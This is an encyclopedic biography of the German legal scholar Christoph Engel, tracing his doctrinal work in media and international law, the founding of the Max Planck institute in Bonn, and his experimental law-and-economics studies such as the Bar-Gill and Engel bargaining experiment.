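# Christoph Engel: legal scholar and director at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods

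## How did Christoph Engel become a professor of public and media law?

Christoph Engel, born in Cologne in 1956, is a German legal scholar who was a director of the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods in Bonn from 2003 to 2025. He began by interpreting statutes and treaties, mostly in international, media and economic law, and later became known for testing legal questions with experiments and, more recently, with large language models (AI systems trained on very large amounts of text). The criminology catalogue KrimDok, in *Engel, Christoph 1956-*, gives his main fields as media and communications law and economic law, while Academia Europaea's *Christoph Engel* lists experimental law and economics first.

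A German lawyer who wants a university chair has to qualify for legal practice and then for scholarship. The first state exam follows university study, and the second follows practical training. The lawyer then completes a doctorate and the Habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, which usually requires a second, larger thesis. The Habilitation comes with a licence to teach specific subjects. For example, Leipzig University's profile of a lawyer who completed the procedure in Hamburg in 1998 lists a treatise on public companies and a licence for constitutional, administrative and European Community law.

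These qualifications take a long time to complete. In *Der Verwaltungsakt in der Lehre Otto Mayers*, the public lawyer Schmidt-De Caluwe, born in 1956 like Engel, reports passing the state exams in 1983 and 1987 and completing a doctorate in 1992 and the Habilitation in 1998, six years after Engel completed his.

Along the way, candidates mostly write legal doctrine, the systematic interpretation of statutes and rulings that courts and most German legal scholars practice. Doctrine matters in broadcasting, for example, because the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, guarantees freedom of reporting by broadcasting but, as Engelke notes in *Die Interpretation der Rundfunkfreiheit des Grundgesetzes*, does not lay down how the state is to secure it. Who may run a television station therefore depends a great deal on how lawyers read one short phrase. A doctrinal scholar asks which broadcasting systems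 the text, the precedents and the rest of the constitution require or permit, and tries to produce an answer that a judge could adopt. Finding out which system informs viewers better is not part of that work. Engel was comfortable working this way for his first fifteen years or so, but his later work departs from it.

### Tübingen and the doctoral thesis

According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Engel became a research assistant in 1980 to Hans von Mangoldt, who taught public law and public international law in Tübingen. He passed his first state exam there in 1981. In 1983 he moved to the Max Planck Institute for Comparative Law and Private International Law in Hamburg. He took his second state exam in Hamburg in 1987 and received his doctorate from Tübingen in 1988.

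Engel's doctoral thesis was *Völkerrecht als Tatbestandsmerkmal deutscher Normen* (Engel 1989), which its imprint identifies as a Tübingen dissertation of 1987. The title means "International law as an element of German norms", an element being a condition that must hold before a rule takes effect. Engel's introductory example comes from pension law. A German statute credited people with time spent in military service "during a war", and international law has its own definitions of when a war begins and ends. This raised the question of whether the statute referred to those definitions or used the word in its own sense and, if it did refer to them, whether it was allowed to.

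Engel had originally planned a different study, on how far the government's foreign-policy acts bind the other branches of the state. Going through the case law, he found that courts and scholars accepted the binding effect without reservation when the act was an element of a German norm, either directly or through an incorporated rule of international law, and otherwise rejected it as unconstitutional. An ordinary legislative majority could therefore shift the separation of powers in foreign affairs by how it drafted a statute. Engel writes that no one was yet aware that statutory references to such acts might be a constitutional problem.

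The difficulty is that international law can change after Parliament has approved a treaty by statute. A partner may terminate the treaty, or the parties may agree on a new reading of a clause. If German courts keep applying the old version, Germany either breaches international law or does more than it requires. If they follow the new one, the approving statute becomes a "dynamic reference", meaning that Parliament has adopted a text that others can keep rewriting. The Federal Constitutional Court regards dynamic references as unconstitutional in principle. Engel asks whether the court's objections apply here too, perhaps with even more force, or whether the constitution provides a special justification in foreign relations.

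He examines each type of reference in turn, mostly in the same order. He starts with the objections, such as missing publication, foreign influence on German law or the loss of parliamentary control. He then turns to possible justifications, such as the Basic Law's openness towards international law, and in some places expressly weighs the two against each other. He treats abuse separately, as a limit on what would otherwise be permissible. The book is very orderly, and its table of contents gives a reasonable idea of what German doctrine looks like.

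The Max Planck Society gave Engel its Otto Hahn Medal, an award for young researchers, for this thesis in 1988. In the preface, he thanks von Mangoldt for teaching him, with "benevolent persistence", to combine doctrinal rigor with readability. He also thanks his superior in Hamburg, Ernst-Joachim Mestmäcker, for repeatedly giving him the time to finish.

### Mestmäcker and the law of markets

Mestmäcker was one of the leading German competition lawyers of the postwar decades and a pupil of Franz Böhm, a founder of the Freiburg school of ordoliberalism. Ordoliberals hold that competitive markets depend on law. In their view, the state must set rules that stop private firms from shutting out competitors, and rules must also bind the state, since it can shut out competitors just as effectively. Broadcasting and telecommunications were an obvious place to apply this idea in the 1980s, because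 public monopolies had long run both and private stations were only just arriving.

Engel came to this field through international law. He published an article on the international law of telecommunications in 1985 and a paper on public broadcasting monopolies under the European Convention on Human Rights in 1987, the latter in a symposium volume that Mestmäcker edited. He and Mestmäcker also wrote about the influence of European Community law on German broadcasting (1990, with two other authors) and compensation claims arising from the embargo against Iraq and Kuwait (1991). In 2010, Engel contributed the chapter on Mestmäcker to a collection in which pupils portray twentieth-century German-language private-law scholars, so he counted himself a pupil, though his own subject was public law.

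The influence of Engel's teacher, Mestmäcker, is easiest to see on the first page of Engel (1992), *Planungssicherheit für Unternehmen durch Verwaltungsakt*, a book about the security that an official permit gives a firm for its planning. Engel cites him in support of the view that market economies outperform planned ones largely because competing firms cope with uncertainty better than a planning bureaucracy does. He then uses this view to question his own project, asking why the law should relieve firms of uncertainty if they are good at coping with it.

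Engel answers, drawing on the economist Oliver Williamson, that firms use contracts and organization to reduce uncertainty to a level that suits the business they have chosen. They lack these tools against uncertainty that the state creates. A firm may negotiate with an authority, but it agrees because the authority can threaten to act alone. Engel therefore gives little weight to the observation that authorities rarely use their power to impose new requirements on a plant they have already licensed. The power would be ineffective only if it also produced no negotiated concessions and no "anticipatory obedience". This argument, from the introduction to a book of administrative law, concerns how a rule affects people's behavior even when authorities do not apply it.

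The rest is legal doctrine and a good example of how he practiced it. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act makes it hard for an authority to take back a favorable decision. If the decision was lawful, the authority may revoke it because of new facts only if the public interest would otherwise be at risk. If the law has changed, the holder must also not yet have used the permit. If neither the facts nor the law has changed, the authority may revoke the decision only to prevent serious harm to the common good. According to Engel, the lawmakers wrote these rules with private house-builders and students on grants in mind. Environmental law had since introduced so many ways of reopening an industrial permit that the exceptions had become more important than the principle. He wanted to recover general categories from these many special rules and then criticize the rules using what was sound in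 the old Act.

A long footnote illustrates the method. The jurist Wolf-Rüdiger Schenke had proposed that when a permit becomes unlawful only after its issue, the authority should be free to choose between the strict rules on revocation and the laxer ones for decisions that were unlawful from the start. Engel concedes that permits can become unlawful later and that the strict rules would still apply in some cases under Schenke's reading. But he rejects the proposal because the legislature had deliberately made an exception here to the principle that the administration must keep to the law, in order to protect people who relied on the administration's decisions. The dispute is about which reading makes the best sense of the statute as a whole, and it does not depend on how often authorities revoke permits or what firms do when that happens.

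Yet he keeps noticing incentives. If a permit was unlawful from the beginning, the Act appears to protect only the money the holder stands to lose, not the permit itself. Engel replies that once a firm has built its plant, the compensation will usually be so high that the authority leaves the permit in place for budgetary reasons. He also observes that large industrial projects go through years of expensive approval proceedings, and that this burden lets authorities and affected neighbors extract concessions the procedure does not formally provide for. Making the finished permit less binding would weaken the firms' bargaining position. He offers no data for either claim, but both are plausible guesses about behavior, of a kind doctrinal writers often make.

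He concludes that even in the most sensitive fields a permit still gives a minimum of protection. He then asks how a firm might obtain the same protection where it needs no permit, and proposes a binding official statement that the authority has no objection. He considers whether this statement is a toleration, a piece of information, a promise, a waiver or a permit, and classifies it as a declaratory administrative act. The classification matters because each category has its own rules on how firmly the statement binds the authority.

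### The broadcasting book and the chair in Osnabrück

A second, much longer book followed a year later. Engel (1993), *Privater Rundfunk vor der Europäischen Menschenrechtskonvention*, concerns the position of private broadcasters under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention protects freedom of expression but allows states to license broadcasters, and to restrict expression where this is "necessary in a democratic society". This leaves open how far a state may go in keeping private stations out or admitting them only on tight conditions. Engel had prepared for the book with articles on that phrase (1986), on public monopolies (1987) and on the connection between the freedom to transmit and the freedom to receive (1988). Like his doctoral thesis, the book deals with how German law relates to a legal order that German institutions do not control.

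It is not clear which of the two books earned Engel the Habilitation. One library record describes *Planungssicherheit* as a Hamburg habilitation thesis of 1991, and another describes *Privater Rundfunk* as his habilitation thesis, dated 1993. His curriculum vitae dates the qualification to 1992 and names no thesis. *Privater Rundfunk* looks like the better candidate because it has 487 pages against 195, and because the imprint of *Planungssicherheit*, unlike that of his printed dissertation, has no thesis note. But this is only an inference, and he may have submitted both.

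Engel became full professor of public law at the University of Osnabrück in the year of his Habilitation, with a chair for media and communications law. He also wrote outside media law. Besides books on cable television and the legal order of the media, he lists a 1995 study of waste disposal by mixed public and private companies, which covers antitrust law, local government law and public procurement.

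Throughout these years Engel worked on the problem of concentration in private television. The German states regulate broadcasting jointly by treaty, and the 1991 version limited how many channels a company could run and how large a stake it could hold in them, to keep any one company from dominating public opinion. Engel published a 29-page analysis of the provision in 1993. Two years later he contributed a much longer piece to a volume of expert opinions and reform proposals published by the state media authorities. By then reformers were discussing a limit based on a company's share of the audience, and Engel wrote a separate article on measuring television use, which such a limit would require.

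Once a legal limit depends on audience share, the method of counting viewers becomes part of the law. Somebody has to decide who counts as watching, over what period and on which channels, and a company's right to expand may depend on the answer. Engel's doctoral thesis dealt with a similar question about international law. In both cases, a norm refers to something that lawyers did not make, and they have to work out on what terms it may do so. The states adopted an audience-share model in 1996, with a threshold of 30 percent. Engel returned to it in 2005 to ask whether the share was a fixed limit or merely one indication among many. Mestmäcker also continued to work on the subject, and the University of Mainz's *Schriftenverzeichnis Maerz 2021* (2021) lists a report he co-authored for the national commission on media concentration in 2000.

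Legal interpretation can establish what such a threshold means and whether the constitution permits it, but not whether it promotes diversity of opinion, which depends on how owners, editors and viewers behave. The first clear sign of Engel's interest in questions of this kind is an article he published in English in 1994, around his second year in Osnabrück, "Legal Responses to Bounded Rationality in German Administration", in the *Journal of Institutional and Theoretical Economics*. Bounded rationality is the idea, which goes back to the social scientist Herbert Simon, that people decide with limited information, time and powers of calculation. Applying it to public administration means treating officials as people who make predictable mistakes, and the law as something that might help them make fewer.

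The article is the earliest in Engel's list of peer-reviewed journal publications, and the next did not appear until 2001. His interest at the time probably came from institutional economics rather than from psychology. He had reviewed the German edition of Williamson's main work in 1993, and Williamson's theory of the firm starts from bounded rationality. In 1994 he also wrote a lawyer's reply to the economic theory of "efficient breach", according to which a party should be free to break a contract when it gains more than the other side loses. He was still reading economists and arguing with them as a lawyer when he left Osnabrück in 1997 to head a new Max Planck project group in Bonn.

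## How did a temporary research group in Bonn become a Max Planck Institute?

The Max Planck Society, the research organization that had already employed Engel in Hamburg, runs permanent institutes but also sets up project groups to work on a subject for a limited time. When that time ends, the society may close the group or turn it into an institute. A project group therefore ranks well below an institute. *Handbuch zur Institutsgeschichte* (Henning and Kazemi 2016), a handbook on the society's institutes, has entries only for "real" institutes and research centers, and mentions most temporary groups only in passing.

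The Max Planck Society dates the start of the Bonn group to 1996, while the institute that grew out of it gives 1997, and the group's first activity report starts in October 1997. Both dates may be right. Henning and Kazemi warn that the society's Senate, which decides on new institutes, sometimes votes years before anyone starts work, and that people often confuse the date of the vote with the date work began.

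It is less clear why the society chose common goods, as the group called its subject in the early years. *Between Think Tank and Law Faculty* (Kunstreich and Vogenauer 2022) describes the cluster of law institutes the society already had by the 1960s, in a tradition that combined comparative law with policy advice. The best clue comes from the papers of Hans Zacher, the society's president in the early 1990s. According to the catalogue entry in Archivportal-D's *Publikationen und Vorträge, Beiträge zu Festschriften und anderen Werken*, they include ideas from 1991 and 1992 for an institute on environmental law, or on the "law of natural common goods". Zacher also wrote an essay on how to conserve and distribute such goods. The project group's original German name meant "Law of Common Goods", so the group probably grew out of Zacher's plan, though the entry does not mention it. If it did,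 someone dropped the word "natural", which left room for subjects such as the Internet.

### What the institute meant by collective goods

The *Report 2020–2023* of the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods defines collective goods as all goods whose provision and enjoyment a community treats as its own concern. Economists usually define public goods more narrowly, as goods that nobody can be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Clean air roughly fits both conditions.

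Household waste collection is an ordinary private service by the economists' test, because a collector can drive past a house that has not paid, and a truck full of one street's rubbish has no room for the next street's. But a household that avoids the fee by dumping its rubbish in the woods creates a problem for everyone nearby, so towns commonly make collection compulsory and decide how to share the cost. This makes waste collection a collective good under the institute's definition.

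Under this definition, almost anything can become a collective good if enough people treat it as one, and the definition doesn't help decide whether they should. The institute partly dealt with this drawback by making it a research question. Besides understanding collective-goods problems and finding better solutions, it wanted to understand the political, legal and economic processes through which people define these problems and choose among solutions.

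Collective goods also differ in what their providers have to do. In a 2000 working paper in the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods' *Discussion Paper Series*, Holzinger compared global warming, biodiversity and siting conflicts by their "aggregation technology", meaning the way individual contributions combine into the total. For the climate, only the sum of emissions matters, so each country is tempted to leave the cuts to others. A waste incinerator serves a whole region but has to stand in one town, so the region has to persuade or compensate a single unwilling party rather than get everyone to contribute a little.

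### Waste, the Internet and the nation state

The project group mainly studied waste law and policy, how to govern the Internet, and how the nation state was becoming one level of government among several.

While in Osnabrück, Engel had already written about waste. Germany was a good place to study it because of the Dual System, a scheme for collecting used packaging. In 1991 the federal government required manufacturers and shops to take back the packaging they sold, but excused those who joined a scheme that collected packaging from households. Industry set up the Dual System alongside municipal collection, hence its name, and firms funded it by paying for the right to print a green dot on their packages.

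An economist would look first at the fee. If it rises with the amount of packaging, firms have a reason to use less. They have no such reason when the town pays for disposal out of general charges. A political scientist would notice that the government, instead of running the scheme itself, threatened firms with a burdensome duty and offered them a way out. The authorities in Engel's 1992 book on permits obtained concessions in a similar way, because they could otherwise act alone.

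The scheme posed a legal problem because it brought competitors together in a single nationwide organization, and a waste company that failed to win its business had few other customers for the same service. Antitrust law exists largely to prevent such concentrations of power, but nationwide household collection is hard to organize without some cooperation. Lehmann examined this conflict in a 1999 paper on the scheme's antitrust implications, listed in the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods' *Discussion Paper Series*. Engel's 358-page book on waste law and waste policy, *Abfallrecht und Abfallpolitik*, followed in 2002. The subject suited the group well because it required economics to explain why firms joined and law to identify the antitrust problem.

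The Internet work centered on a German-American study, "Global Networks and Local Values". Engel co-chaired its steering committee at the US National Research Council from 1997 to 2000, and the committee's book appeared in English and German in 2002. As the title suggests, a global network can bring local values into conflict. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany, whereas the US constitution generally protects such speech, and a page posted in one country is readable in the other. Germany can tolerate the American standard on German screens or try to enforce its own against people who live elsewhere. The project outlasted the committee. In *MPI on Collective Goods*, a short notice about the new permanent institute, Wielsch still named the project as the main place for the institute's Internet research.

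The political scientists did more of the work on the third subject. In 1999, for instance, Knill and Lehmkuhl wrote about the different ways in which European policy changes its member states, and Knill and Lenschow about why states often implement European environmental law badly. Engel had examined the legal side of the same development in his doctoral thesis, on the terms under which German law may adopt rules that others can rewrite. By 2001 he was using his colleagues' vocabulary in an article for the *European Law Journal*, where he treated the European Charter of Fundamental Rights as a changed "political opportunity structure", meaning the openings that institutions give people who want to get something done.

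### From project group to permanent institute

Engel headed the Bonn group from its founding in 1997. Adrienne Héritier, a political scientist, joined about two years later to lead the group's researchers in her field. According to the European University Institute's *Adrienne Heritier*, she held a chair in public policy in Florence from 1995 to 1999 and was a director of the Bonn group from 1999 to 2003. Short histories of the institute sometimes credit Engel and Héritier together with founding it, but these dates do not support that.

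On March 14, 2003, the Senate decided to turn the group into a permanent institute. Peter Gruss, the society's president at the time, defended the decision in the Max Planck Society's *Max-Planck-Institut zur Erforschung von Gemeinschaftsgütern in Bonn gegründet* (2003), saying that the society was meeting its duty to innovate even in financially difficult times. Less than three months later, the Senate resolved to close twelve of about 270 departments by 2007 to reduce a deficit and make room for new research, according to the society's *Bis 2007 werden zwölf von 270 Institutsabteilungen geschlossen*. The institute formally came into being at the end of August.

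Héritier left the same year for a joint chair in Florence, and the society replaced her with an economist, Martin Hellwig, which changed the institute a good deal. His group worked on the theory of collective goods using mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. For example, a town deciding whether to build a park would like to know how much the park is worth to each resident. But residents will understate the value if they expect to pay according to their answers, and exaggerate it if they expect to pay nothing. Economists use mechanism design to find out which rules, if any, would make honest answers worthwhile. The group later also analyzed the financial crisis.

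After Hellwig retired in 2017, the experimental economist Matthias Sutter took over as co-director. In 2023 Axel Ockenfels joined as another director, with a group on economic design and behavior. By then the institute consisted mainly of lawyers and applied economists, and the political scientists who had shaped its early years no longer had a director of their own.

### Engel's group and its graduates

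Engel first brought in psychologists to support his work in behavioral law and economics, which studies how law affects behavior, using findings about how people make decisions. The institute's *Report 2017–2020* traces the institute's first independent research group to these psychologists. Andreas Glöckner led this group, "Intuitive Experts", from 2007 to 2013. Three more groups followed, on moral courage, economic cognition and changes in social norms.

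The group's last staff list, for 2020 to 2023, gives a fair picture of its mix of disciplines. Of its eight postdoctoral researchers, two were psychologists, two were lawyers, three combined law with economics and one combined law with computer science. The three in law and economics each held two doctorates. Of the fourteen doctoral students in the group itself, eight were lawyers, four were economists and one combined economics with computer science. The last, Nina Grgić-Hlača, was a computer scientist whom the group shared with a Max Planck institute in Saarbrücken. The computer scientists joined late, mostly around 2020.

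Young lawyers in such a group had to satisfy both the institute and the German law faculties. Since 2009 the institute has kept a list of leading journals in each discipline, and its researchers on regular public-service contracts earn a bonus for publishing in them. In the 2023 version, the seven law journals that earn researchers a full bonus are all in English, and most are devoted to empirical or economic work. An article in *Archiv des öffentlichen Rechts* or *Der Staat*, where German public lawyers publish doctrinal work, earns half the bonus. Yet a lawyer who wanted a German chair still needed the Habilitation, for which law faculties usually expect doctrinal work.

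The group reports that all its lawyers who completed the Habilitation became full professors. It names nine with chairs in Germany: Florian Becker in Kiel, Indra Spiecker and Alexander Morell in Frankfurt, Stefan Magen in Bochum, Anne van Aaken in Hamburg, Jörn Lüdemann in Rostock, Niels Petersen in Münster, Emanuel Towfigh in Wiesbaden and Stefanie Egidy in Mannheim. Four more former members held posts abroad, at Washington University, ETH Zurich, the University of Zurich and HEC Paris.

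This is a remarkable record for one research group, but the figure covers only those who finished. The group does not report how many lawyers began a Habilitation there and gave up, or how many never wanted an academic career. Some members left for other work, including one economist who went to the finance ministry and another who went into industry. In its last report, the group was as glad about the German chairs as about the posts abroad, because the chairs gave their holders a chance to gradually open German legal debate to the social sciences.

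### Outside roles and honors

Engel also joined the academic advisory council of the German economics ministry in 1997 and was its vice-chairman from 2004 to 2008. From 2013 to 2016 he chaired the humanities section of the Max Planck Society, which includes its law institutes. At Erasmus University Rotterdam, he held the Sanders Chair from 2012 and then a chair for experimental law and economics until 2023. His work had moved far from media and communications law, the subject of his chair in Osnabrück. In 2023 he became a senior distinguished research fellow at ETH Zurich, where Stefan Bechtold, a former member of his group, runs a center.

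Academia Europaea elected Engel a member in 2002. He received an honorary doctorate from the Hebrew University in Jerusalem in 2017 and joined the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences in 2019. The honor that best reflects his standing in his adopted field is the lifetime award of the European Association of Law and Economics. The association gives it for significant contributions to law and economics, especially for developing the field in Europe. Guido Calabresi, one of the founders of the economic analysis of law, received it in 2004. The association lists Engel's award under 2023 but presented it at its Turin conference in September 2024, as the institute noted in *Christoph Engel receives lifetime award* (2024), so his curriculum vitae gives the later year.

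Two months after the Turin conference, the University of Copenhagen gave him an honorary doctorate for his contribution to the same field. He marked the occasion with a talk on how AI is transforming law, according to the institute's notice, *University of Copenhagen awards Christoph Engel an Honorary Doctorate* (2024).

### Retirement and a new name

A Max Planck department usually depends on its director, and Engel's was due to close when he retired. The group planned for this years ahead and shifted more of its money to doctoral students, who still had time to finish. Several senior members moved to posts elsewhere, but Engel hired four new senior researchers for the remaining period. One of them, Johannes Kruse, arrived in November 2023 and began a Habilitation that he would have to complete on outside funds. The group set its closure for August 2025, and Engel became director emeritus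 that October.

At the end of 2025 the institute dropped the name it had used since 2003. The Max Planck Society's *Max Planck Institute for Behavioral Economics* describes an institute that studies the roots of economic behavior and how institutions can improve people's decisions. It no longer has a law department. Its two departments are Market Design and Behavior, under Ockenfels, and Experimental Economics, under Sutter, and it also has an independent research group on behavioral economics and data science.

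## Why did a legal scholar turn to experiments, and what did they find?

Engel regards law as a way of changing what people do. A legislature responds to a problem, such as tax evasion or reckless driving, with a fine, a tax or a duty to inform, and expects people to act differently. Whether they will is a question of fact, so lawyers need evidence of how people behave. In 2025 Engel and five current or former members of his group edited a volume whose title means "Public law as an order of behavior". Its subtitle is "A new paradigm", according to the Max Planck Institute's *Books*.

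German constitutional law already raises such questions, because courts can review any statute or official decision for proportionality. This test requires the state to pursue a legitimate aim by means capable of advancing it, and whether a measure can work is a question about behavior. Yet traditional legal thinking in continental Europe is "rather remote from empirical research and statistics", according to the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods' *What do judges have to count (on)* (2016).

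Economic theory can mislead lawyers who rely on it instead of running experiments. In the textbook account of deterrence, people consider separately how severe a sanction is and how likely they are to suffer it. Friehe, Langenbach and Mungan (2023) found in an experiment that participants took a severe sanction as a sign that enforcement was likely. The same theory implies that damages and a fine of equal size deter equally well, since the wrongdoer pays the same amount. Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2024) found that participants took much more care when they faced damages than when they faced a fine, arguably because damages compensate the victim. The Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods counts both studies among the work of Engel's group.

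### From borrowing theories to collecting data

Engel argued for this view of law long before he ran experiments. In 1998, a year after moving to Bonn, he published an essay whose title means "Legal scholarship as applied social science" in the first volume of the project group's book series. The essay's subtitle refers to the task of legal scholars "after" the legal order has opened itself to social-science theory, so he seems to have taken the opening for granted and asked what scholars should do with it.

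At the time he mostly borrowed from economists, who can predict a good deal by assuming that people know what they want and choose accordingly. Psychologists gave him reasons to doubt this assumption. In 2002 he wrote an article about institutions for the Max Planck Society's magazine called "Crutches for our Hobbling Reason". His book *Generating Predictability* (2005) deals with a related problem. If people decide in many different ways, others can't easily foresee what they will do. Institutions may be useful because they make behavior predictable enough for strangers to deal with one another.

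A year later, Engel and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer edited *Heuristics and the Law*. Heuristics are rules of thumb that people use instead of weighing all the information they have. Many American scholars of behavioral law and economics treated them as sources of error, whereas Gigerenzer argues that they often serve people well. A lawmaker who agrees with him has less reason to correct people's heuristics and more reason to write laws that people can follow by using them. Engel's chapter applied the idea to social dilemmas, in which everyone would be better off if all contributed, but each person gains by letting the others do so.

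He then analyzed other people's experiments in meta-studies, which are statistical analyses of many earlier studies. His 2007 meta-study covered oligopoly experiments, in which participants play the few sellers in a market. For more than a hundred papers, Engel calculated how close the sellers came to charging a monopolist's price. Competition authorities need to know this when they judge whether a merger will make it easier for the remaining firms to keep prices high. His 2011 meta-study covered dictator games, in which one participant receives money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. A purely selfish person would give nothing. In the experiments Engel collected, participants gave away about 28 percent on average, though more than a third gave nothing.

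Meta-studies can compare many conditions without new experiments, because every experimenter has to fix details, such as the number of sellers, that are not the point of the experiment. But nobody assigned those details at random across laboratories. If experiments with two sellers show more collusion than experiments with four, other differences between the experiments may be the reason.

Among the peer-reviewed articles Engel lists, the first to report original experiments appeared in 2011. One was about how a new rule of customary law emerges, a question from international law, in which he had trained. In another, he and Michael Kurschilgen tested what happens when courts can revise a copyright deal after the work has become a blockbuster. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend recent work, called the copyright study a "very interesting IP experiment".

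### How an experiment on law works

Suppose a lawyer wants to know whether penalty clauses make people keep their contracts. Comparing real contracts with and without such clauses won't answer the question, because parties who distrust each other are more likely to insist on a penalty. An experimenter avoids this problem by randomly assigning which participants get the clause. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar in everything else, so a difference in behavior is probably due to the clause.

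In an incentivized experiment, participants' choices determine how much real money they earn, so pretending to be more generous or law-abiding than they are costs them money. In a vignette study, participants read a description of a case and judge it, and the experimenter randomly varies a detail, such as whether the defendant apologized. A vignette can come much closer to a real legal case, but participants lose no money by giving an answer they wouldn't act on.

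### Bargaining without property rights

Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, used an incentivized experiment to test an idea of the economist Ronald Coase. The idea is that if bargaining costs nothing, contracts are enforceable and both sides are rational and well informed, a good will end up with the person who values it most, whoever owned it at first. The initial allocation affects only who gets richer. The textbook version also assumes perfect property rights, which hold against everyone. Bar-Gill, a law professor at Harvard, and Engel asked whether contractual rights, which bind only the other party, would be enough to produce the same result. For example, a landowner may have no legal right to stop a neighbor's noise but can still pay the neighbor to keep quiet.

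They recruited 216 students at a laboratory in Hamburg and paired them at random. Every participant received 40 units of experimental money. A token was worth 30 units to one player in each pair, H, and nothing to the other, L, and both knew this. L named a price, and H could only accept or refuse. The experiment had three versions, each with 36 pairs:

- In Baseline, L owned the token and offered to sell it to H.
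- In Take, H had the token, but L could take it if they reached no deal. H was therefore paying L to leave it alone.
- In Destroy, H also had the token, but it became worthless unless the two made a contract. This stood for a world in which people can keep taking a thing back from each other.

Suppose L asks for 20 units. If H agrees, H ends up with 40 − 20 + 30 = 50 units and L with 40 + 20 = 60. If H refuses, both normally end up with 40. H would gain even at a price of 29, so standard theory predicts that in all three versions L asks for almost 30 and H accepts. Bar-Gill and Engel suspected that people would behave differently. H might resent paying for something H already possesses, and L might misjudge how strong that resentment is. If so, more deals should fail without property rights, and L should ask for less.

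They later repeated the Take version but called taking "stealing". They also ran versions in which whoever started with the token had to earn it by counting the ones in ten tables of ones and zeros.

| Version | Deals accepted | Average price L asked |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78% | 20.97 |
| Take | 78% | 19.97 |
| Destroy* | 85% | 19.03 |
| Take, called "stealing" | 64% | 20.00 |
| Baseline, token earned | 83% | 20.78 |
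| Take, token earned | 64% | 19.52 |
| Take, earned and called "stealing" | 79% | 17.91 |

*Acceptance is for the 33 offers that left the token with H.

In the three main versions, property rights had no statistically significant effect on the number of deals or the price. Standard theory also predicted behavior poorly, since roughly a fifth of the deals failed and L asked for about 20 units instead of 30. The most common demands were 15, which splits the gain from the deal equally, and 20, which is half of H's money. H usually refused anything higher. When bargaining failed in the Take versions, L took the token in 27 of 39 cases even though it was worthless to L, probably to punish H for refusing.

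Property mattered slightly more in the additional versions. When the token was earned, fewer deals succeeded in Take than in Baseline, but the difference was only weakly significant and disappeared when the instructions also mentioned stealing. In that version, L asked for significantly less, as if recognizing that H had a stronger claim.

Finding no difference is weaker evidence than it may seem. With 36 pairs in each version, Bar-Gill and Engel could reliably detect only fairly large effects, roughly a fall in successful deals from 78 percent to 50. They could have missed a smaller but still important loss. Their society also had only two members, whereas the main advantage of property over contract is that an owner doesn't need a contract with every stranger who might take the thing. They cite an earlier experiment in which unclear property rights did matter once the group was larger than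 two.

Bar-Gill and Engel continued this work in *How to Protect Entitlements* (2017), which examines how strongly the law should protect an entitlement when people are imperfectly informed. In a 2024 experiment, they isolated an advantage of property that concerns thinking rather than fairness. Owners with an enforceable right don't need to work out whether they would win a fight over their property.

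### Rule followers, young offenders and judges

Much of Engel's other work is about why people obey rules. In *People Are Conditional Rule Followers*, Desmet and Engel (2021) gave participants an arbitrary rule and found that they were more likely to follow it the more of their peers did so. Because the rule was arbitrary, a wish to prevent harm is unlikely to explain the result. It resembles a well-known pattern in experiments on collective goods, where many people contribute if they expect others to. Engel and Bettina Rockenbach reanalyzed data from one such experiment and found that contributions fall over time mainly because these people meet others who contribute nothing and then reduce their own contributions. If rule following works the same way, a violation that others see may do more harm by leading them to break the rule than it does directly, and lawmakers might benefit from telling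 people how many others comply.

After a 2015 laboratory experiment on probation, Engel also evaluated a real program in Cologne with the economists Sebastian Goerg and Christian Traxler. It gave serious young offenders more intensive personal support during the first six months of probation. The plan was to assign offenders at random to ordinary or intensified support and compare how many reoffended. But too few offenders in the city qualified for a reliable comparison, because a handful of relapses could create or hide a difference between such small groups.

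The three therefore also compared offenders who barely qualified for the program with those who barely missed the eligibility threshold. These two groups should be much alike, so a sudden change in reoffending at the threshold is probably due to the program. In their 2022 article, they report that the program appears to have reduced reoffending and that the effect seems to have lasted at least three years. This comparison is informative mainly about offenders near the threshold, and the benefit was strongest among the less serious cases, so it would be risky to expect the same benefit for offenders with the worst records.

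*Lucky You*, Engel's 2022 study of the Federal Constitutional Court, uses court rulings instead of experimental participants. The court has published its rulings online for more than twenty years, and panels of three judges, called chambers, decide most complaints. The membership of these chambers changes repeatedly, and judges can't influence the changes and can only partly predict them. Engel could therefore estimate how the time judges have served together affects their decisions, with little risk that they had chosen colleagues they agreed with. According to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, greater familiarity among the judges helps the applicant.

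Judges who know each other may find it easier to agree on granting a complaint, since a chamber has to be unanimous, but this is a guess. It is also unclear whether experienced chambers are too generous or new ones too strict. Either way, an applicant's chances depend partly on something unrelated to the merits of the case.

### Can a laboratory game say anything about real law?

Many lawyers object that nobody in a laboratory owns land, fears prison or has a lawyer. Economists discuss this as a conflict between internal validity, meaning confidence that the experimenter's change caused the effect, and external validity, meaning confidence that the effect also occurs elsewhere (Schram 2005, *Artificiality*). Removing other influences helps to identify the cause but makes the situation less like the one the law regulates.

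In his inaugural lecture in Rotterdam in December 2012, published as *Legal Experiments: Mission Impossible?*, Engel acknowledged that experiments still met considerable resistance among legal scholars. He went through their concerns and used an example experiment to show how to address them. His study with Bar-Gill also addressed a possible objection, that participants don't regard a token the experimenter hands them as property. The two made participants earn the token and called taking it stealing, so they could test what the objection predicted.

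Kathryn Zeiler, a legal scholar who later commented on that study, takes a position between the two sides. In *Cautions on the Use of Economics Experiments in Law* (2010), she considers critiques based on external validity "often misplaced". But she also criticizes some legal scholars for the "problematic habit of applying results from experiments directly to law and policy", and argues that they should apply well-supported theories instead. By this standard, Bar-Gill and Engel's result is a reason to doubt that resentment usually ruins bargains, but scholars should not cite it as a reason to weaken property law.

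In *Using Experiments to Test Criminological Theory*, the American criminologist Daniel Nagin describes an online experiment that he, Engel and Charles Lanfear published in 2025. Each participant received £6. A "thief" could take £3 from a "target", and in most versions "guardians" could spend their own money to fine the thief, though the target got nothing back. Guardians paid to punish thieves, and fewer thieves took the money when the possible fine exceeded the gain. But concern for others had a far larger effect than the threat of a fine, which deterred only participants who cared little about others.

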